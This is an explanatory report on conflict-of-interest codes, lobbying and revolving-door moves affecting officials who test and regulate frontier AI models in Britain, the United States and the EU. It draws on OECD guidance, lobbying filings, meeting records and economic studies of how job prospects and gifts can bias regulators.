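# Conflict-of-interest codes for lobbied officials and revolving-door rules for AI regulators

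## What are conflict-of-interest codes and revolving-door rules, and whom do they bind?

Conflict-of-interest codes are rules that keep public officials' private interests, such as shares, gifts and family ties, from influencing their decisions in office. Revolving-door rules govern moves between a regulator and the industry it oversees, in either direction. Governments have long applied both to people who supervise banks or approve medicines. A newer group of officials tests and regulates the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that build those models, usually called frontier developers, lobby and hire these officials, many of whom came from those companies.

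Suppose an engineer at a government institute is testing whether a company's unreleased model could help an attacker break into a power grid. She owns shares in the company, and last week one of its managers offered her a job.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* to member governments. The guidelines define a conflict of interest as a clash between an official's public duty and private interests that "could improperly influence" her work. Because the definition says "could", the engineer has an actual conflict as soon as she starts the test, even if she goes on to write a fair report. If the shares or the offer influenced her findings, the OECD would call that misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

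If she kept the shares but worked on the institute's payroll software and tested nobody's models, her conflict would be potential. It would become actual on the day her manager moved her to the testing team. If she had sold the shares and turned down the job, but a newspaper still listed her as a shareholder, the conflict would be perceived (the OECD's word is "apparent") because outsiders would suspect an influence that did not exist. They could not tell this case from a real conflict, which is a large part of why codes require written records.

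The OECD's definition of a private interest includes family interests, personal affiliations and otherwise legitimate outside activities as well as money, so a husband who worked for the company would count. The OECD also notes that negotiating a future job while still in office is widely regarded as a conflict in itself. The engineer's job offer therefore matters even if she never bought shares in the company.

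### The tools

Disclosure is usually the first step. A new official lists her relevant interests in writing when she takes up the post, renews the list regularly, usually every year, and reports any change promptly. The list need not be public. The OECD sees a stronger case for publication for more senior officials and accepts internal disclosure for junior staff. It also warns that declaring an interest does not resolve the conflict it creates.

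Divestiture, or selling the asset, is the cleanest remedy for a financial interest, and an official can complete it before her first day. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are, is a weaker substitute. Selling is harder when the company isn't publicly traded, and it doesn't remove friendships, loyalties or hopes of a later job. It also may not satisfy the official's political superiors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Collin Burns gave up equity in the developer Anthropic to direct the US testing centre and lost the post after four days.

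Recusal means standing aside from a decision while staying in the job. The official does not vote, join the discussion or receive the papers. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that seldom recur and a change of duties for those that last. This advice fits frontier AI badly because the field has few companies. Tom's Hardware counts five major American laboratories, so a regulator's engineer who owns shares in one and cannot work on its models misses much of the work. Her shares might also affect how she judges the other four, since a critical report on a rival helps the company she has invested in.

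A waiver is official permission to act despite a conflict that the rules would otherwise forbid. A superior or an ethics office might grant one because the interest is tiny, or because nobody else at the agency can do the work. The second reason will come up often in a field short of experts. Generous waivers can make a strict code as lax as a weak one, and the public will only find out if the waivers are published.

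While she is in post, three further tools govern her dealings with the company. Gift limits cap or ban meals, travel and tickets. The OECD advises governments to check that their limits also cover newer benefits, which for an AI official might include free use of an expensive model. Meeting records log who met whom, when and about what. They don't directly prevent anything, but they let journalists, auditors and rival companies see who had access to the official. Under limits on job talks, she must report any approach from the company, then either refuse it or stop working on the company's models while she considers it. Some codes also require her to ask permission before negotiating.

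After she leaves, a cooling-off period applies, a set time during which a former official may not take certain jobs or may not lobby former colleagues. The lobbying ban is much milder, since she could join the company the next day as long as she did not lobby her old team on its behalf. The OECD also expects former officials not to exploit privileged information when they look for work, a duty that would especially constrain anyone who has tested several competitors' unreleased models for weaknesses.

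Some of these tools apply at more than one stage. Disclosure starts at appointment and continues through the job. Recusal can serve as a cooling-off period for new officials, when a recruit from industry agrees not to work on matters involving her former employer for a year or two.

The OECD cautions that a code that is too strict may be unworkable or deter people from public office. Restricting movement between the public and private sectors can also keep governments from gaining skills they lack. Little is known about how often people make such moves. The OECD found that only nine of its member countries collect data on them.

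### The two sides of a lobbying contact

Governments can regulate lobbying by writing rules for lobbyists or for the officials they lobby. Rules for lobbyists typically require them to register, name their clients and report their spending. Codes for lobbied officials set out how ministers, advisers, civil servants and outside experts should handle meetings, records, gifts, hospitality and job offers when someone tries to influence them.

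| | Rule on the lobbyist | Rule on the official |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duty | Anyone who meets the legal definition of a lobbyist | Anyone who holds a post that the code covers |
| Who can punish a breach | A registrar, regulator or court | The official's employer or minister; a prosecutor in serious cases |
| What escapes | Contacts by people outside the definition, such as a chief executive or a scientist | People who work beside officials without holding a covered post, and many who have left |

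Disclosure rules that bind ministers can cover contacts that lobbying laws miss. In late November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke by telephone to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister pressed both men about their research and about what governments should do. A law that defined lobbyists as hired consultants would miss those calls, and one that applied only when a company made a request might miss them too. A rule requiring ministers to publish their contacts with frontier developers would cover the calls regardless of who made them.

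The rule for officials also has gaps, and AI institutes are prone to them because of how they recruit. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page for the US centre under its former name, offers guest researcher arrangements and non-profit collaborations as well as federal jobs. A code written for employees may not cover a guest researcher who works beside them and sees the same results. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) described how Stanford University lent him to the US institute at no cost to the government, under a law that lets outside bodies pay for people who become full federal employees. An employee code would cover someone in his position, though an outside body still pays the salary.

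The OECD treats a breach as at least a disciplinary matter, with prosecution for the worst cases, but an employer can discipline only people who still work for it. A cooling-off period therefore needs another means of enforcement, such as a statute with penalties, an enforceable contract or a sanction on the company that hires the former official. Conflict-of-interest codes can also be enforced against companies. The OECD suggests that a government can cancel a tainted decision or contract and bar the company that benefited from future contracts.

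### The bodies that test and regulate AI

"AI regulator" is a loose term, because some of the bodies that know most about frontier models cannot order a developer to do anything. The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and both have since renamed theirs.

The British one is now the AI Security Institute, or AISI. The web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes it as a research organisation within the government's science department. It tests the most powerful models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its work depends on companies' agreement. When Burnham called for more openness, 10 Downing Street announced that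 he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that it was "not a regulatory organization". Congress had never authorised or funded it when Reich left in January 2025, and it still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It issues guidance, such as the draft released for public comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 NIST added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its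 earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models whose makers had reduced or removed the safeguards for the purpose, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Testing is only part of the centre's job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also makes it industry's primary point of contact in government and gives it the task of protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An official there can favour developers simply by carrying out these duties, without any private interest, and no conflict-of-interest code covers that.

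The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and oversees the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, a binding law that lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. Reich used the office as his example of the traditional coercive force of government. National authorities in the member states enforce other parts of the Act. Older regulators elsewhere also have legal powers over AI used in their fields; Kelly's examples at CSIS were lending and employment decisions.

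Ministers and their advisers belong on the list too, because they set the budgets and write the laws. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order gave security officials a further role. It set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or pre-clearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Yet the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap. The government finalised the framework in August but had not published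 it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. Outsiders will struggle to spot a biased decision if they cannot compare it with the criteria.

Some members of Congress want to give federal agencies binding powers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports on a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Neither bill had become law by late November 2026.

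### Why consent matters

Testers at AISI or CAISI have no right of access to a developer's models, whereas a drug inspector can still enter a factory after annoying the manufacturer. If a tester annoys a developer, the next model may arrive late, with fewer days to test it, or not at all. Her institute therefore has its own reason to stay on good terms with the company, in addition to her hope of a job there. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts from serving the public interest towards serving the regulated industry. A conflict-of-interest code can address the tester's job prospects, but it cannot give the institute a right of access.

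Reich thought the companies gained too much from outside testing to withdraw, since it lets them say that someone else checks their work and may help them if they are sued after a disaster. To his knowledge, none had left by January 2025. Refusing could also hurt them. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* cited the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic as a reason to doubt how voluntary the American system is, and reported that OpenAI itself wanted mandatory testing by the centre. Companies therefore seem unlikely to withdraw outright. Quieter bargaining seems more likely, because detailed agreements with each company settle how testers access a model and how the two sides share the results.

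The same benefits make a tester's judgement worth influencing, even though she cannot block a release. Reich worried that the public would read the institute's tests as a safety certificate, however often its staff denied that they were one. A mild report would then have commercial value. If a conflict of interest tainted the report, the OECD's remedy of cancelling the decision would achieve little, because there would be no licence to revoke.

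Rules on officials have the advantage of resting on the government's power over its own staff, so they require neither a law binding developers nor developers' consent. For example, the British government can forbid AISI staff who test a company's model from owning shares in that company, even though AISI cannot compel the company to hand the model over.

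## How do AI companies court officials, and who has moved between them?

AI companies court officials by hiring lobbyists and asking for meetings. They also host dinners, sign partnerships with governments, share unreleased models and pay for some of the experts who advise officials. U.S. lobbying spending is the easiest part to measure, because federal law requires companies to report it every quarter.

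### Lobbying in Washington

Between July and September 2026, the AI chip designer Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each amount was a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined total at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in the filings total $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying and the two developers under the lobbying law's, so the three amounts are only roughly comparable.

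Anthropic and OpenAI spent little on lobbying in 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). OpenAI spent $380,000 over the full year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double what it had spent a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

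Older technology companies still spend as much or more. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023. These companies also lobby on privacy, tax and competition, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI lobbying. Neither Infobae nor UA.News gives a 2026 figure for Meta or xAI.

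OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models and on safety oversight, and its lobbyists contacted the Commerce Department, among others. The department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs such evaluations. Companies disclose which agencies they contacted but not which officials, so outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's filing whether its lobbyists reached anyone who tests its models. A meeting log kept by the officials would show whether they did.

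The companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing by the American centre, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports the more careful view of Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, that the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win an industrial policy that supports them. Rules on releasing new models also became urgent for them after the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns.

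### Meetings and hospitality

British ministers publish their meetings, so campaigners and journalists can count them. By August 2026 Labour ministers had met Silicon Valley companies over 200 times in under two years, according to reports cited by Bicer (2026). Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *شركات التكنولوجيا... نفوذ سياسي في بريطانيا* says the Guardian counted at least 639 ministerial meetings with the technology sector in the two years to October 2025, over 100 of them with Google. This larger count includes lobby groups such as techUK and starts under the previous Conservative government. Groups campaigning for children's online safety attended 75 meetings in the same two years.

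Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary and so the minister responsible for AISI, met Anthropic in January, February and March 2025. On 10 February he also held separate meetings with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) summarises redacted documents on these meetings that officials released under freedom of information law. Kyle and Anthropic discussed energy and future AI summits. In one meeting, Kyle also told the company, whose models AISI tests, about the institute's change of direction and explained why the government was renaming it.

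Ministers court the companies too. Anthropic had asked for its meeting, but Kyle himself asked Hassabis for a further discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any task. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reports that the government invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" its AI framework weeks after the 2024 election. Kyle defended the meetings as a way to get value for the public. A raw count of meetings can't distinguish a company pressing for weaker rules from a minister seeking advice or investment.

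Spotlight on Corruption, an anti-corruption group, examined meetings on data centres held between July 2024 and June 2026 for its report *Zoned Out*. Ministers met 137 businesses, which attended 242 times in total and made up 79% of the organisations present. Among permanent secretaries and directors general, the most senior civil servants, 95% of such meetings were with businesses and the rest with regulators. These figures come from *Zoned by the Applicants* by europeanpowell, who advised on the report. Data centres are a planning and energy matter, so the proportions may be different for meetings about testing or regulating models.

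Published records also leave out political advisers' meetings. Varun Chandra, business adviser to the then prime minister Keir Starmer, met Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. He offered to help Oracle's British head meet Starmer, and Joel Kaplan of Meta gave him feedback on Britain's "regulatory landscape". According to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*, the Guardian needed twelve months of information requests to confirm the meetings. The Cabinet Office called the newspaper's request for the rest of his diary "vexatious". Matt Clifford, who led AI policy as an unpaid adviser, also kept his meetings out of the published record.

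Hospitality figures specific to AI are scarce. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) covers hospitality from every industry at six British departments. Senior officials at the business department accepted hospitality 3.8 times a week between February 2023 and June 2024, the highest rate of any group. Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, received 68% of the hospitality connected with events.

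### Partnerships, models and borrowed experts

Governments also partner with and buy from the companies whose models they test. They often record these partnerships in a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent that usually is not legally binding. In early 2025 the British government and Anthropic agreed to explore how Anthropic's Claude model could help people use public services. Kyle later announced an agreement with Google Cloud to modernise public computer systems and train up to 100,000 workers. He told technology companies that good offers would win them access to "the biggest client in the country". AISI belongs to the department he ran, so a harsh test report could embarrass AISI's own minister as well as the developer.

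Early access to models is harder to classify. AISI and CAISI need it to do their work, but the developer decides how much to share beyond the agreed minimum, and a tester who sees an unreleased model weeks before anyone else gets something many researchers would want.

Companies and wealthy donors also pay for expertise inside government. The Tony Blair Institute, which according to Bicer gets most of its money from Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, placed senior staff in the British technology department. openDemocracy found that the Ellison Institute of Technology did the same and that the British AI firm Faculty sent an employee. The Blair institute also hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme, then immediately lent that person back to do the same job. A rule against lobbying former colleagues would be hard to apply to someone who is working with them again.

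Outside experts can also have undisclosed interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article by seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology firms. An October 2024 note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies. The paper opposes the article's position, but readers can check the affiliations independently.

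### What experts said in 2024

Much of this influence leaves no public record, so one way to study it is to interview people who have seen it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with people at think tanks, three European and one British. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

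| Channel | Interviews naming it | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and standards, for example by invoking an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, panels and "salon dinners" |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and promoting friendly researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models such as GPT-4, or publicising only flattering uses |
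| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to engineers and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Revolving door | 6 or fewer | Hiring former congressional staff, and paying for technical posts in Congress |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, and favours such as speaking invitations that fall below reporting limits |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write technical standards |
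| Information overload | 1 | Swamping officials with comments |

Most of the channels near the top don't require a gift or job offer, so conflict-of-interest codes would hardly affect them. An official can adopt a company's view of which risks matter without owning shares in it or wanting a job there. Gifts and job moves, which the codes do cover, came up less often.

The interviewees disagreed about job moves between government and AI companies. Two did not consider them a major issue yet. Others expected them to increase once governments had rules to enforce, partly because companies would want the contacts of the people who wrote the first rules. One thought the moves might become as common as in the defence industry. Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. A third complained that government ethics offices reviewed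 AI conflicts less rigorously than those in older fields because they didn't understand the companies or the jobs in them.

The numbers show how many interviewees thought a channel was important after seeing it on a list. Interviews of this kind cannot show how often companies use a channel or whether it changes any decision. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and their list of interviewees identifies none as a regulator or a tester at a safety institute. They also looked for harmful influence and left aside the ways industry might improve policy. Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

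The answers are also dated. At the time, no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One interviewee said that developers were not trying to use regulation to shut out competitors because they had not yet sold their products successfully, but the largest developers have since done so.

Later researchers have studied documents instead of interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of large AI events for known methods of corporate influence and found 27 patterns. Shaping the public story about AI was among the most frequent, which fits the interviews, where agenda-setting was also prominent. But news coverage over-represents disputes that reporters noticed.

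*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,664 public comments sent to American agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. This gives little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments. It doesn't rule out influence in private, where nobody else can read what a company submits.

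### Who has moved

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the British institute in April 2024, and he is now its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that market forces pushed laboratories towards speed over caution and that governments could help them coordinate. He had also grown uneasy about safety work that might speed up AI development. His essay is also a recruitment notice, but it shows that people who leave a company may be more worried about it than their new colleagues are.

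The American institute named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in the same month, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). He had left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

Many politicians and their aides have moved the other way, from government to technology companies. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* lists several who worked for the former prime minister Rishi Sunak. The Nerve describes a defence official who joined Palantir, which sells AI and data software to governments but does not build frontier models.

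| Date | Person | Former post | New post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company to government** | | | | |
| April 2024 | Geoffrey Irving | Team leader at DeepMind, earlier at OpenAI | UK AI Safety Institute, now chief scientist | Irving |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, earlier OpenAI | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | Akin (new post only) |
| By May 2026 | Collin Burns | Anthropic | Director of the US centre, for four days | Tom's Hardware |
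| **Government to company** | | | | |
| 2018 | Nick Clegg | UK deputy prime minister | Head of public policy at Meta, now an AI investor | Bicer; City AM |
| By 2023 | Top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer | US Senate | Public policy executive, Microsoft | Wei and colleagues |
| 2023 | Cédric O | Senior French official | Co-founder of Mistral | Wei and colleagues |
| 2024 | Laurence Lee | Second permanent secretary, UK Ministry of Defence | Senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive | The Nerve |
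| Not stated | Liam Booth-Smith | Chief of staff to Rishi Sunak | Head of external affairs, Anthropic | City AM |
| Not stated | Cassian Horowitz | Communications aide to Rishi Sunak | Executive digital communications, Google | City AM |
| By August 2026 | George Osborne | UK chancellor of the exchequer | Head of international expansion, OpenAI | Bicer |
| By August 2026 | Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | Bicer |

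Elizabeth Kelly's move was more closely tied to model testing than most. She left the US AI Safety Institute, which she had directed, in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the institute's earliest testing partners. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, worked in the White House in the first months of 2025. Investors have also moved into government, including David Sacks in Washington and Ian Hogarth in London.

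Lee's move is more concerning than Osborne's. Osborne left the Treasury in 2016, seven years before either safety institute existed, so OpenAI cannot have been rewarding him for decisions about safety tests, though it may well value his contacts. Lee helped write the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy in 2022 and met Palantir at least nine times between 2021 and 2023, then went to work for it the following year. Rules on job talks and cooling-off periods exist for moves like this, but the timing doesn't show that he favoured Palantir while in office.

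There is evidence of what Mistral gained after Cédric O left office. He had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, but after co-founding Mistral he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A code covering only his conduct in office would not have applied to this lobbying, but a lobbying ban on former officials might have, depending on whom it barred him from contacting.

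Nobody appears to have published a complete count of moves between frontier developers and the bodies that test or regulate them. The closest is a partial British count by Spotlight on Corruption, reported in UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres* (137 is the number of businesses, not meetings). Between July 2024 and September 2026, 38 ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers took jobs at companies operating in the AI sector. Nine came from the technology department, including former officials responsible for AI policy. The AI sector is broad, so frontier developers may account for only a few of the 38.

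An older study by Transparency International UK allows a rough comparison with other fields. It counted 604 jobs that 217 former ministers, senior officials and advisers took between January 2017 and June 2022. Of those jobs, 29% overlapped with the person's old policy area, and in defence 81% did. No one has calculated the equivalent for AI.

Both counts cover only senior ranks. An engineer who spent two years testing models at AISI and then joined a company that made them would probably appear in neither, although she would know more about the tests than a former chancellor does. The table is also skewed towards senior people, because newspapers follow prime ministers and their aides, and towards Britain, where an official committee published advice on many such appointments that reporters could use. The number of names beside each company is therefore a poor guide to which one hires the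 most officials.

A list of moves also cannot show that anyone did a favour. An official may join a company because it pays well or because few other employers need her skills. To find a favour, an investigator would have to compare her decisions about that company with her decisions about its rivals, or with the decisions of colleagues who stayed. For AI institutes, that would require test reports and staffing records, many of which are confidential.

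## How could favours, access and job prospects bias a regulator?

A tester at an AI institute might go easy on a company because she hopes to work there, used to work there, or feels indebted to it for its generosity. She might also have come to see AI as its engineers do, or depend on them for information she cannot get elsewhere. These five mechanisms need different remedies. A code can require her to report job offers, past employment and gifts, but she would have nothing to report if she merely shared the engineers' outlook. Testers would also still depend on the company for information even if none of them cared about money.

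Favours, access and job prospects also differ in how aware the official is of what she is doing. An official who softens a report to win a job is making a calculation that a simple formula can describe.

### Leniency as a job application

Suppose the engineer who tests a company's unreleased model is deciding whether to play down a weakness she has found. Leniency pays her if

**rise in the chance of a job × pay gap × discount for delay > expected penalty + value she places on duty**

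The pay gap is the extra money she would earn over her whole time at the company. The discount is 1 if she can start at once and falls towards zero as a cooling-off period delays the job or makes it less likely. The expected penalty is the chance of exposure times the loss she would suffer if exposed. The value of duty is the sum below which she would refuse to slant a report even if nobody could find out.

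These numbers are invented for illustration. The company would pay her $400,000 a year more than the government does, and she expects to stay three years, so the pay gap is $1.2 million. A mild report would raise her chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, so with no cooling-off period, leniency is worth $120,000 to her. Exposure would cost her $1 million, but she puts the chance of it at 2%, so the expected penalty is $20,000. She values doing her duty at $60,000. The gain exceeds the total cost of $80,000, so she plays the weakness down.

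A two-year cooling-off period reduces the gain, partly because later money is worth less to her. If she discounts it by 10% a year, the gain falls to $99,000, which is still enough to make her lenient. The company may also lose interest while she waits, since knowledge of this year's models and tests goes out of date quickly. If the wait halves the extra chance of a job she gets by being lenient, the gain falls further, to about $50,000, and she reports the weakness in full.

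| Illustrative case | Gain from leniency | Cost of leniency | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling-off period | $120,000 | $80,000 | Lenient |
| Two-year delay, company still just as interested | $99,000 | $80,000 | Lenient |
| Two-year delay, extra chance of a job halved | $50,000 | $80,000 | Strict |
| Same delay and halved chance, pay gap of $2 million a year | $248,000 | $80,000 | Lenient |
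| No delay, chance of exposure 7% | $120,000 | $130,000 | Strict |

In this example, the delay works mainly because her knowledge goes out of date, and impatience adds little. A company could undo much of the effect by promising early on to hold a post for her, so a cooling-off period also needs limits on job talks. The fourth row shows why a delay that deters a junior tester might not deter someone whom a developer would pay largely in shares. In the last row, a modest rise in the chance of exposure has as much effect as the two-year wait. Having a second tester check her results might raise the chance by that much.

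The least well-supported number in the example is the ten-point rise in her chance of a job. If the company barely notices who wrote the report, the rise might be one point, leniency would be worth $12,000 to her, and no rule would be needed to keep her honest. But the mechanism can work without any promise from the company, as long as she believes that it hires people who have been easy to deal with.

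The formula also assumes that any official would slant a safety report for enough money. Some would refuse any sum, and a cooling-off period restricts their careers without changing their reports.

### When toughness wins the job

Job prospects might even encourage a tester to be rigorous, because going easy on a company could lower her chance of being hired later. Companies that hire former officials may want people who understand the technology and the rules, and missing an obvious weakness suggests that she does not.

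The economist Yeon-Koo Che theorised in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) that the hope of an industry job can lead officials to invest in expertise that also makes them better regulators. In his theory, an official who expects to strike a deal with the company may also search harder for violations, because she has nothing to trade until she finds one. The government may then do best to tolerate some collusion to get the extra searching. In AI, such an official could be a tester who searches hard for a model's weaknesses and then understates them in her report. The company would have good reason to hire her, having seen both her skill and her discretion.

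David Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) defends job moves on different grounds. A public utility such as an electricity company hesitates to build a power station if the regulator might cut prices once the money is spent. A regulator who hopes to join the company later has a reason to be lenient and let it earn a return, so the company invests more and customers can gain. The argument carries over poorly to safety testing, because frontier developers already invest heavily and the public gains nothing when a tester overlooks a dangerous capability.

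Che's first argument fits AI better, because developers employ staff to attack their models and look for flaws. The engineer's success at breaking a model is direct evidence that she could do that work. A rival developer might also want her, but only if it can learn what she found. Institutes keep many of their results confidential, so the company whose model she tested may be the only employer that knows how good she is.

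A cooling-off period weakens this incentive too. With the same invented pay gap, a tester who masters a new method of attack might raise her chance of a job by five percentage points, which is worth $60,000 to her. If learning the method would take evenings and weekends she values at $40,000, beyond anything her post requires, she learns it. Under the two-year delay that halves her chances, the reward falls to about $25,000 and she doesn't bother. The delay cuts the rewards for leniency and skill by the same proportion. Whether it improves her work depends on which of the two the company was paying for. We can't determine that from theory, but records of what officials did before they changed jobs can help.

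### What a small gift does

Gifts can sway a decision even when the recipient expects nothing further from the giver. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) designed a laboratory experiment to isolate this effect. They recruited 740 students in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017).

In each round, a student acting as decision maker bought one of two products for another student, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely prizes, so anyone could compare them. The experimenters paid the decision maker a fixed wage of 20 tokens and told her to choose what was best for the client. The producer whose product she bought received 16 tokens.

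Before the decision maker chose a product, one producer could keep a token or give it to her, in which case she received two. He did not yet know how good his product would be, so the gift carried no information about quality. He never learned which product she chose, and the computer matched her with new people in the next round, so she had nothing to gain by returning the favour.

Recipients often returned the favour. According to the online appendix by Malmendier and Schmidt, a gift made them 29 percentage points more likely to choose the giver's product than in rounds where nobody could give one. The increase was still 27 points when the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible buyer would want it. When a producer could have given a gift but didn't, his chance of a sale fell by 15 points.

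The decision makers knew that the gifts had swayed them. In Malmendier and Schmidt's 2012 version, which covered the first 356 students, the decision makers estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64% of the time, which was almost exactly right. They thought other decision makers had done worse. Most also said the producer gave gifts to influence them. Training that only warns officials about a donor's motives would therefore seem to offer little protection.

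When students bought for themselves, gifts swayed them less, and a much worse product gained nothing from one. Malmendier and Schmidt explain the difference with a short model. A decision maker cares somewhat about everyone's earnings, and a gift multiplies the weight she puts on the giver's earnings by some number *k*. If the giver's product is worth Δ tokens less to the client, she still buys it when

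***k* > 1 + Δ/16**

where 16 is the value of the sale to the producer. For a product six tokens worse, the gift has to raise the giver's weight by only 37.5%. If she is buying for herself, and cares a quarter as much about others' earnings as about her own, the gift has to multiply his weight by 2.5. Returning a favour is easier when somebody else pays for it.

A regulator's decisions always put other people's money or safety at stake. A delayed launch may cost a developer a great deal, while the public's loss from an overlooked weakness is uncertain and spread over many people. Malmendier and Schmidt's model would predict strong effects in such a case, but they built it to fit results they already had, so its success in explaining those results is only weak support for it.

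Other features of the experiment make it only a rough guide to how officials behave. The students were playing for a few euros, had no professional reputation to protect and could not refuse the gift. Only one producer could give in any round, because two gifts might have cancelled out. If every frontier developer invites the same official to dinner, the effects may also cancel out, so that she favours no single developer. The dinners could still bias her towards developers in general and against the public, which offers her no hospitality.

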